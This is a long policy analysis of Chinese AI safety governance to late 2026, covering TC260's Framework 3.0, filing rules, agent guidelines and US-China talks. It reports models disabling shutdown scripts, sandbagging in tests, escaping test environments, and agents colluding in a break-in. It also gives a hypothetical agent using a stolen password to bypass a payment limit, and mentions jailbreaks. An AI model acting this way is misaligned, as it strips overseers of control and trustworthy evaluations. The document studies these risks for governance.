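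The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Xi's statement in July that the means of preventing loss of control needed to improve in good time. One reason to slow down is to allow time for that improvement. The official position appears to be that China can improve its safeguards while developing at full speed. That may be true of labelling or filing, but it is less convincing for a model that can get round its test environment, as Kimi K3 had just done.

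Beijing did favour restraint on military AI. Also in September, its deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Limits on weapons would apply to states, including the United States, whose use of military AI Chen had just described as a threat, whereas a slowdown in development would also apply to Chinese companies. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Xi discussed AI with Trump during a three-day visit to the White House later that month. The Foreign Ministry may therefore also have had a tactical reason not to accept an American proposal in public a few days before the visit.

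## September 2026: the third safety framework

TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan and a day after Chen Yixin's essay appeared. Chen had described AI mainly as a tool used by China's enemies. The committee added the risk that a model, without any enemy's involvement, breaks rules, deceives its testers or attacks a computer system because this helps it finish a task.

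Framework 3.0 is advisory, like the 2024 and 2025 editions. According to China Daily, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark for supervising companies.

The CAC again guided the drafting, but the named organisers changed. In 2025 the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the work. The official release notice for the new edition, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, along with other unnamed institutes and companies. CNCERT/CC may have been among them. Although the emergency centre is no longer a named organiser, the new edition gives cyberattacks a section of their own.

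### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opened by describing a year of technical progress. Models had become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through hard problems. Companies had made agents available to ordinary people by building them into work assistants, personal assistants and phones. The framework described this as a move from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks".

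The preface describes two immediate consequences. Attackers can use AI to automate their work and carry it out on a larger scale, which upsets the old balance between attack and defence. And because AI systems are now more closely connected to the physical world, a security failure online can spread there. The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the next round. TC260 wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating" trend of this kind, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction would exceed human prediction and control.

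A summary of Thorbecke's October column describes self-improvement as a trend that AI "may show", but the Chinese phrase *yi xianxian chu* (已显现出) means that AI has already shown it. The drafters left open only whether people would lose control of the process. In 2025 they had written that a sudden "leap" in intelligence could not be excluded, without explaining what would cause one. Self-improvement could cause such a leap, and they now treated it as already under way.

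If AI development accelerated, regulators could struggle to keep up. If a laboratory needed twelve months to build a new model, and each model halved the time needed for the next, the second would take six months, the third would take three, and the whole series, however long, would take less than two years. TC260 revises its framework once a year, so every model after the first would arrive between two editions. Real progress would probably be less smooth, because laboratories also need chips, electricity and time for experiments.

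The wording may have a Chinese source, since it closely resembles the July 2025 warning by Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo. But the idea was common by 2026. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in June that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap.

Chinese companies have continued to pursue what the committee warned about. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". That month the Party journal Qiushi went further than the committee and published a text on an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and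 threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take the text as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

TC260 did not call for that either. On the page after the preface, the committee made promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). In the next clause, it made preventing and defusing risks the starting point and end point of the work. As in 2024, the committee did not explain which goal should prevail.

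The pairing was easier to accept in 2024, when the framework placed uncontrollable AI in the future. If AI is already speeding up its own development, faster innovation also speeds up the process that the drafters want people to watch. A company that uses agents to design its next model would serve the first priority and add to the risk at the same time. The preface recommends "attention and vigilance" in such a case but does not assign the task to anyone. Neither the preface nor the five principles that follow it names a capability level at which a developer should stop or wait.

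### Loss of control as a fault in the model

In 2024 TC260 listed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk of using the technology, and its countermeasure was an emergency plan for users in important sectors. The third edition still lists AI that escapes human control among the risks to society as a whole, which the official English version calls "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. But TC260 also added "behaviour deviating from expectations" to the risks from models themselves.

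The entry covers a model that breaks rules to complete a task. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The 2024 loss-of-control scenario did not include deception.

The new classification also changes who has to deal with unexpected behaviour. The committee arranged its technical countermeasures in the same order as the risks, so those for unexpected behaviour belong with the measures for models, algorithms and data, which are mostly the developer's responsibility.

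A text box gives three examples, which the drafters attribute to "industry reports" without naming a company or model. In the first, models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In the second, models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed their actions, to get a more favourable result. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of it and enter real outside systems.

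The drafters concluded that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI and to trust safety evaluations. Framework 1.0 had cited no experiments or incidents. The fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, now also identifies out-of-control behaviour by agents as a "prominent" risk.

The three examples show two of the three conditions for loss of control, ability and tendency. Companies add the third, access, when they connect an agent to their mailboxes and bank accounts. None of the examples was loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still correct or stop the systems afterwards.

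### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

TC260 divided the cyber risks into three kinds, the first of which is the spread of attack skills. A person can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and might build an autonomous cyber weapon and pass it on to others. The 2024 edition had already warned that AI lowers the skill an attack requires, so the autonomous weapon is the more significant addition.

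The second risk is that defence falls behind. Many security products compare network traffic or files with fixed rules and samples of earlier attacks. If an AI system rewrites its malicious code after each failed attempt, the next version may not match any sample. The committee feared a "structural" failure of such products. It added that uneven AI development upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. Chen had made this complaint at greater length about the American lead.

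In the third case, an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack, without anyone ordering it to, and carries out the attack. In severe cases, this could cause large incidents without warning. A hospital's security team would see the same stolen passwords and traffic as in a criminal attack, but the police would find only a company that had given its agent an ordinary task.

According to a second text box, this can happen because developers give agents access to networks, files and the means to run programs. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and live monitoring are all too weak, strange reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. Strengthening those three safeguards is the obvious response, and it fits the danger much better than the 2024 measure for cyberattacks did. But isolation and monitoring depend on whoever runs the agent,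 and a criminal would leave them out.

### Open-weight models and weapons

The passage on unreliable safeguards covers both open and closed models. TC260 wrote that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. Its 2025 warnings were about flaws that pass from one model to another and criminals who retrain models, while the new sentence addresses the underlying problem that an open release cannot be undone.

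The committee is equally critical of closed models. It says that their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at distinguishing between situations. The last complaint fits the experience of Hugging Face, which in July found restricted American models less useful for investigating a break-in. By criticizing both kinds of model, the committee could warn about open models without going against national policy by recommending closed ones.

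The countermeasure that drew most notice in China concerns users of open-source models. In the longer Chinese text of Wen's television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the host says that Framework 3.0 draws red lines by prohibiting certain acts in downloading and using these models, but does not list the acts. China Daily's English excerpts omit the remark about red lines and keep only a general reference to managing "open-source ecosystem safety", which makes the new edition sound milder.

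The framework is advisory, so a company that violates one of its prohibitions does not break the law just by doing so. Its rules for users also do not govern a developer's decision whether to publish a dangerous model.

The preface and principles contain little new on weapons. The preface does not list CBRN weapons among the year's changes. The committee called for research into consensus guidelines on "catastrophic risks", but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, already quotes that request from an earlier version of TC260's framework. The preface's emphasis on hacking is consistent with the scientists' statement from London in April, which treated biological attacks as the slower danger.

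### Which passages come from the events of 2026

The framework cites no sources for its examples, so they can be linked to particular events only by wording and dates. The table lists the firmest link first.

| Passage in Framework 3.0 | Likely source | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI always under human control | Xi's speech in Shanghai, 17 July | Very firm: the same items in the same order |
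| Models break out of a test to raise their scores and enter real systems | The break-in at Hugging Face, July | Firm: motive and method both match |
| AI changes the balance between cyberattack and defence | Mythos, April | Plausible, but TC260 had similar worries in 2024 |
| AI shows a self-accelerating trend | Claims about Mythos in June; Zheng's warning in 2025 | Uncertain |
| Models disable shutdown scripts and hide their abilities | Laboratory tests | Weak as a link to 2026, since similar findings are older |

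The break-in example in the text box almost certainly refers to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, or to one very like it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents wanted to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The motive is the best clue, because an ordinary hacker would have no reason to care about a test score.

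Hu and Qin (2026), in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, list several similar cases in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real outside systems during tests. They caution that some of the test environments had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so not every case was an escape. TC260 also allowed for such mistakes, since its example mentions faulty configuration as well as software flaws.

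The second box refers to advanced models that repeatedly got past the limits of their test environments. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so at the British AI Security Institute in August, but the framework came out only a month later, and the drafters may already have finished the passage when it happened.

The first two rows suggest different kinds of influence. Xi's sentence shows that the committee followed the leadership, as expected. The break-in shows that an American company's finding about a danger could enter an official Chinese text within about two months, though this finding was easy to accept because it was embarrassing for the American side.

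### An office agent with email and payments

TC260 put the management of agent risks in a separate appendix, which takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half of the document. The main text sorts the risks into four groups: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. To see how they differ, suppose a furniture maker has an office agent that reads the accounts mailbox, compares invoices with orders and pays suppliers.

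The first decision is whose identity the agent uses. If it logs in as the finance director, it can read the director's private mail and approve payments of any size, and so can anyone who steals its login. The agent needs its own account, with access to one mailbox and a limit on each payment.

Next, the agent reads its instructions and makes a plan. The director writes "clear everything outstanding by Friday", meaning the unread messages, but the agent pays every unpaid invoice, including two that are in dispute. A fraudster could cause a worse result with an invoice containing hidden instructions to pay a different account first. TC260 counts both the misunderstanding and the hijacked goal as planning risks, although they need different remedies.

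The agent then has to use tools, such as a service that looks up suppliers' bank details. If an attacker controls that service, the agent can plan correctly and still send the money to a thief. Finally, the agent stores the false account number in its memory. Even if the company discovers the fraud, deletes the email and replaces the lookup service, the agent will pay the thief again next month unless someone also corrects its memory.

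A June guide, separate from TC260's framework, gives safeguards for most of these steps. The news site Xinhuanet and CAICT published it with other organisations. According to Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), assistant agents should have only the permissions they need, defences against malicious instructions in what they read, and protected memory. A person should review high-risk operations. In financial services, a person must review every operation that involves money, but a furniture maker would probably fall under the general rule and have to decide which payments are high-risk.

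Human review is the most useful of these safeguards and the easiest to weaken. An employee who approves 200 payments a day will soon stop reading them. Review would work better if the employee saw only payments to new or changed accounts and checked each account number by telephone. Protecting the memory from tampering would not have helped here, because the agent stored the false number itself through the normal process.

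The unexpected behaviour described in TC260's first text box could occur in the same office. A supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the payment is over the agent's limit, and the finance director's password is in an old email. The agent might use the password to get round the limit and complete its task, even though no attacker is involved, every tool works properly and the permissions were set correctly. Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security company DARKNAVY, told Hu and Qin that in some of the 2026 incidents nobody had ordered an attack, and the models had chosen to cheat to finish a task or score higher.

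The four groups do not include cooperation between agents. TC260 lists failures that spread from one machine to others, but under embodied AI, such as robots in a warehouse or vehicles that share a road system. Software agents can cause harm together too. Hu and Qin report that in the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The June guide does cover this risk, and recommends that operators verify each agent's identity and monitor the group's behaviour.

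### Regulatory sandboxes and risk grades

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules so that companies can try out a new product under supervision, usually with few users and for a limited time. TC260 included sandboxes in the first of its five principles, as a way to allow for mistakes with new technologies and correct them. It also called for a flexible, dynamic and controllable sandbox in the heading of a separate section on the subject.

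The Chinese word *shaxiang* (沙箱), like "sandbox" in English, also means the isolated computer environment in which engineers test software. TC260 used both senses in the framework. It recommended regulatory sandboxes in its principles to encourage innovation, but warned in its text boxes that models were breaking out of technical sandboxes.

A regulatory sandbox would suit the office agent well. A regulator could let twenty companies use it for six months, cap each payment at 10,000 yuan, and require the companies to report every error. The losses would be small enough for the companies to recover from. A sandbox would do much less for a powerful open-weight model, because the trial ends permanently once people can download the model.

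The committee did limit its tolerance, promising timely action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development.

The grades are meant to show how much caution a system needs. SESEC noted that they date from the second edition. Regulators still judge a system by its use, level of intelligence and scale. According to a state television report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the revision puts more weight on grading and on matching safeguards to the grade. Wen described the result to 华侨网 as a "dynamic balance", in which stricter measures apply when a new product proves riskier and lighter ones when it proves safer.

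That makes sense for the furniture maker's agent, but the method is still poorly suited to models inside a laboratory, including any that a developer uses only to build newer models. The level of intelligence would be a regulator's only reason to worry about such a model, and measuring it requires a test the model cannot cheat.

People from the two named drafting bodies gave different impressions of how good the tests are. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the broadcaster 央广网 that China had built a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails.

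## What developers in China are obliged to do, 2023 to late 2026

Following Framework 3.0 is voluntary. Developers' legal duties come from other texts, above all the 2023 departmental measures on generative AI, which mainly concern the content that models produce for the Chinese public. A few binding rules address misuse, but by late 2026 no known binding rule required developers to test whether a model could deceive its testers, copy itself or escape human control.

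| Text | Force | Who has to act | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Binding | Providers of public services in China | Act against users who break the law | Not covered |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Providers and online platforms | Make deepfakes easier to recognise | Not covered |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding, but on the state | Government bodies | General risk monitoring | Not named |
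| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Advisory | Developers and users of agents | Data poisoning, manipulated algorithms | "Operational loss of control" |
| Industry ministry's benchmark, begun July 2026 | No known duty to use it | Companies that take part | Jailbreaks | Not among the announced subjects |
| Industry commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary | Companies that sign | Testing before release | A general clause on frontier risks |

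### Filing and its tests

The CAC and six other agencies issued the generative AI measures in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China. According to IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026), a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch, and display its filing details once the service is live.

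Whether a service must complete filing depends on its political influence, regardless of how capable the model is. In practice, the requirement covers almost every popular chatbot, since people ask chatbots about news and history. By April 2026, 868 large-model services had completed filing, according to CAC figures that IRM UK cites.

A company applies to the CAC's office in its province, which checks the documents and tries out the model before the national CAC decides. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed can use a simpler local registration. According to the trade publication Compliance Week, the filing package records the model's purpose, data, safety controls, test results and content moderation procedures. Chinese engineers fill it in while they build the product, so filing affects development as well as launch.

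The pass marks come from the requirements that TC260 published in February 2024. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Besides the 90 per cent mark for acceptable answers and the 95 per cent mark for refusals, TC260 said that a model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of ordinary questions. Some of these are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses every question about politics.

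TC260 also requires developers to have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. At least 96 per cent of them must be free of 31 listed risks, which are mostly political, discriminatory, commercial or personal. Officials could adapt this check to cover weapons more easily than any other part of the system, because TC260 already advises developers to leave weapons data out of training, and companies already sample their data for other risks. But a random sample of 4,000 would be a poor way to find a few hundred dangerous papers among billions of documents, so officials would have to change the sampling method as well as the list.

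The emphasis on content follows from the regulator's history. The CAC began as an internet content authority, and it built filing on a registry it had created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what millions of people see. A model that explains to one person how to grow a pathogen has no effect on public opinion, so it doesn't raise the concern that filing was designed to address. Content is also easier to test, since an employee can mark a thousand answers about history in a few days, while testing whether a model helps with a weapon takes specialists and sometimes a laboratory.

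The measures do contain one clear duty on misuse. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must warn the user, restrict functions or cut off access, keep records and report the case to the authorities. If a provider notices a customer asking its chatbot to improve ransomware, doing nothing would be a violation. TC260's requirements add a rule of thumb that providers should suspend users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. This rule depends on the provider's filters, and an attacker who splits the work into twenty innocent-looking programming questions might never trigger it.

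### What falls outside filing

The CAC's April 2023 draft covered generative AI services regardless of audience. The final version covers only services for the public in China and exempts research and internal use, according to a comparison by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The change helped companies and universities that wanted to experiment, but it also left most of the situations in which loss of control might begin outside the measures. For example, a laboratory can train a model, give it access to the laboratory's servers and let it help design the next model without filing anything.

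Open-weight releases also mostly fall outside the rules. Publishing model parameters for anyone to download is not obviously a "service", and the Chinese lawyers who wrote in *Science* in 2025 praised the country's rules for exempting open release. Anyone who builds a public chatbot in China on the downloaded model has to file or register the chatbot, but a foreign user has no such duty.

The filing system still puts some indirect pressure on developers of open models. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a provider that builds on another company's foundation model should use one that has been filed. A Chinese developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open model therefore has a commercial reason to file it. But the developer is not obliged to file before publishing the weights, and filing afterwards does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

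Newer rules follow the same pattern. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI, such as virtual companions. Providers would have to conduct a security assessment and report to the provincial regulator when they launch human-like features, or when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). The user thresholds make sense for emotional dependence, where the harm grows with the number of users, but they would not catch a dangerous model with only ten users.

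Draft measures on ethics review, translated by CSET, would apply to AI research and development. They would make those who do this work responsible for "reasonably controlling risks" and "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness" throughout the process. The principles do not name misuse or loss of control, so an ethics committee could ask a team how it would contain a model that copied itself, or could as easily ask only about consent forms and biased data.

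### The Cybersecurity Law

The standing committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Before the vote, Singh (2025) reported in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* that the amendment would support AI research while strengthening ethics, risk checks and safety oversight.

This put AI safety into a national law, the strongest kind of text in the Chinese system. Under the new article, the state supports basic research and the building of computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and assessment, and promotes the use of AI. The article imposes no duties on developers, so its practical value is that the CAC can cite it when writing measures that do.

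An older provision of the same law is more relevant to misuse. It forbids anyone to supply programs or tools made specifically for breaking into networks. The ban would probably cover someone who retrained an open model to write ransomware and sold it as a hacking tool. It probably wouldn't apply to a general-purpose model like Mythos, which is excellent at finding software flaws but has many other uses.

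### Guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) lists their four priorities: technical foundations and standards, security safeguards, 19 fields of application, and an innovation ecosystem. The guidelines also support the AI Plus target of 70 per cent adoption by 2027, so they are meant to promote agents as well as make them safe.

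The safeguards were the closest any Chinese regulator had come to giving practical instructions on loss of control. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes on its own. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

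Suppose a freight company uses an agent to rebook delayed containers. To follow the guidelines, the agent's developer would need a log that shows when the agent starts cancelling bookings it was never asked to touch, a way to freeze the agent's account at the shipping line, and a record from which staff can restore the old bookings. These measures are ordinary good engineering, and they would also help in the early stages of a more serious loss of control. The word "operational" suggests that the agencies were thinking of agents already in use. The measures would work less well for a model that behaves badly during training.

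The guidelines rank below departmental measures and carry no penalty of their own, so The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, overstates their force in writing that they "require" developers to do these things. The lawyer Wang Xinrui of Shihui Partners reads them as a supporting document for AI Plus, addressed to governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Whether the guidelines are binding may matter little to a state-owned bank. Its managers answer to officials who will expect them to follow guidelines from three central agencies, and they can write the safeguards into contracts with whoever supplies the agent. A start-up that publishes an agent tool for free has no such customer to impose the safeguards by contract.

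A broader ethics guideline from the same month encouraged open-source AI, called for better security in the open-source ecosystem, and warned about "cognitive degradation" from AI-generated content. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told China Daily the guideline emphasises that human leadership must not be weakened.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

A research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre argued in its notice that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance. The benchmark covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. According to Chen, the centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight and to include jailbreaks.

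Jailbreak tests are useful against misuse, because CAISI and CAICT both found in 2025 that the safeguards on popular Chinese models were easy to bypass. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's list for filing, so the centre has probably adopted that list. If so, the benchmark will measure the old content risks more thoroughly and leave out self-replication, deception and weapons. "Value alignment" could in principle cover the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but in Chinese standards the phrase can also mean agreement with official values.

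This happened three months after Mythos and in the same week that Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that measures against loss of control needed prompt improvement. A ministry that wanted to act on Xi's statement could have used this project. It may still do so, since the centre was only starting work.

### What regulators punish

Enforcement shows official priorities better than the written rules do. In April 2025 the CAC opened a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI, part of a series it calls *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. The targets included "undressing" apps, voice and face cloning without consent, services that had not made the required filing, and missing labels. In the second phase the CAC turned to AI-written rumours, impersonation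 and automated accounts.

Much of the enforcement in 2026 again concerned labels, along with new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing. A missing label is easy to prove because an inspector needs only a screenshot.

The courts have gone further than the regulators. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. They had written instructions that made the underlying model bypass its limits on sexual content. The main developer was sentenced to four years, and both appealed. The case shows that a Chinese developer can be personally liable for what a model produces, at least if they deliberately weakened its safeguards. The same reasoning might apply to someone who removed a model's safeguards against helping with explosives.

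Police have also arrested users, rather than developers, for misusing AI to hack. In late 2023, Hangzhou police detained four people who had used ChatGPT to improve ransomware and then extorted a company with it. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, so there was no Chinese developer to hold responsible.

The state can also stop AI transactions. It blocked Meta's acquisition of an AI start-up, according to Caixin Global. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have fined a developer, delayed a release or halted a training run because a model could help with mass harm or evade control. Most of the authorities' powers let them act only on other grounds, such as illegal content, so the lack of cases is unsurprising and is weak evidence about how worried officials are.

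### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

Zhipu had already promised more abroad in May 2024, when it joined Western companies in signing the commitments made at the Seoul summit. Signatories undertook to publish the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. The December text sets no such condition, so a signatory could find in testing that a model gives real help to hackers and release it anyway without breaching the text.

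The updated commitments framework of July 2025 added a clause on guarding against frontier risks. By signing it, Chinese companies jointly acknowledged that they were partly responsible for preventing such risks. But the clause specifies no test, and signatories that do nothing face no known penalty.

Evidence on whether they have kept these promises is thin and mostly from 2025. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The two Chinese companies graded, DeepSeek and Zhipu, did not. Companies may have run private tests that the institute did not see.

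DeepSeek published more that September, when *Nature* printed the company's paper on the R1 model with a long safety evaluation. DeepSeek was unusually candid in acknowledging that jailbreaks made the model much less safe, and that people who ran the downloaded version lacked the extra filter on its own service. The evaluation covered harmful answers but did not examine whether R1 could copy itself or undermine oversight.

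Outsiders have done most of the published testing of Chinese models for dangerous capabilities: Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the American and British institutes. They usually get a model when everyone else does, so if it is open-weight, their findings come too late to affect its release. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, and that under these standards outside evaluators and security researchers are expected to audit open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

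### The general AI law

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. Chambers' legal guide describes the change as a pivot away from a comprehensive law. China has instead written separate rules for each technology or problem, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. Narrow rules are quicker to write and revise, but a danger without its own rule, such as a model that deceives its testers, isn't covered.

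Politics may explain the retreat better than legal technique does. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, the law should have returned to the agenda once Chinese models had caught up, and in 2026 it did. The justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Caixin. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) said China intended to legislate faster, and a Foreign Ministry official repeated the point at the UN in August. Scholars at Zhejiang University released a proposed text in October.

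The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng went furthest, at a press conference on 3 November. Besides the comprehensive law and the life-cycle safety standards, he promised ethical norms and further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He said the government would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fitted.

In remarks that National Business Daily reported at length, Wang spoke of algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy, jobs and emotional dependence on AI. He did not mention loss of control, though an English summary of the news that circulated that week presented the planned standards as partly a defence against it. Life-cycle standards could cover that risk because they would apply to a model during training, so what the drafters do with them is worth watching.

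Wang said the government would push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If the law makes this compulsory and defines an incident to include dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, a developer whose model broke out of a test environment would have to report it, and regulators would get the information they most lack.

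Wang also linked the policy to several AI safety incidents that had occurred around the world in 2026, and said a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them, according to Sina Finance. He almost certainly meant the use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in at Hugging Face. He concluded that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone. He called for joint standards and shared warnings about vulnerabilities, but not for stricter tests for Chinese developers.

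Much of the rest was about making regulation lighter. Wang promised transition periods, lower compliance costs, mutual recognition of regulators' findings and more regulatory sandboxes. Committees such as TC260's working group on AI safety, WG9, will probably do the detailed work. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at WG9's meeting in Shanghai in May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

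### Whether filing could stop a Chinese Mythos

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, said in June that Chinese developers would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the release of Kimi K3 made that plausible. In the United States, Mythos led the White House to improvise what ChinaTalk calls a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime for frontier models.

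Compliance Week argues that Beijing would not need to improvise, because filing already gives the CAC control over when a model is released and the government would only have to extend that control. The argument has some merit, since the CAC has staff who review models, companies are used to submitting test results, and developers would not be shocked to be told to delay a launch. A new licensing system in most other countries would start without any of this.

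Under the rules in late 2026, however, a developer could use or release such a model in several ways without having to file it. It could keep the model in its own laboratory or publish the weights. It could probably also offer the model to a few selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos, since they are not "the public". Only a developer offering a public service in China would clearly have to file, and the required tests would cover subversion, discrimination and copyright. A model that could break into a power company's systems would pass if its answers on these subjects were acceptable.

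To turn filing into a real barrier, the CAC would have to add tests of hacking ability and require filing for open-weight releases. Adding the tests would be fairly easy, because TC260 could write them, and the state cyber emergency centre and several CnAISDA members have the necessary expertise. Covering open-weight releases would be harder, because it would go against the national policy of encouraging open models. Covering internal use would be harder still, because the regulator would have to know what a company was training before the company announced it.

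The CAC could also act without changing any rule. An official can telephone a company and ask it to wait, and few Chinese executives would refuse. Outsiders might not learn of the request. Beijing would probably respond this way if it became alarmed about a particular model in the coming months, and the next developer would have no idea where the limit lies.

Cyber-capable models may not alarm Beijing. One contributor to a ChinaTalk discussion expects China's rules to stay largely the same despite such models, partly because a model that can find and exploit flaws can also help fix them. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, which attackers could download before slower organisations had installed the fixes.

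## Talks with the United States and a Chinese-led AI organisation, 2024 to late 2026

The Chinese and American governments each depend partly on the other for warning of a dangerous model or an escaped agent, because filing gives the CAC no control over the models that American laboratories build, and American rules do not stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights. The two governments have held official talks on AI since May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In July 2026 China also signed an agreement to found an international AI organisation in Shanghai. As far as is publicly known, none of these steps requires a Chinese developer to test a model or delay a release.

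### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

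Neither delegation could do much about the other's complaint, because Yang's department handled relations with Washington and had no role in testing models, and the Americans had not come to bargain over chips. In August 2024 the two governments were still talking about holding a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held one when Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government explained why, but the most likely reasons are the American election and the dispute over chip controls. Beijing had also suspended nuclear arms control talks that summer because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which showed that it would break off security talks over other disputes.

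Biden and Xi produced one statement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, which affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI. Both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their published accounts, which makes it firmer than most of what followed in 2026.

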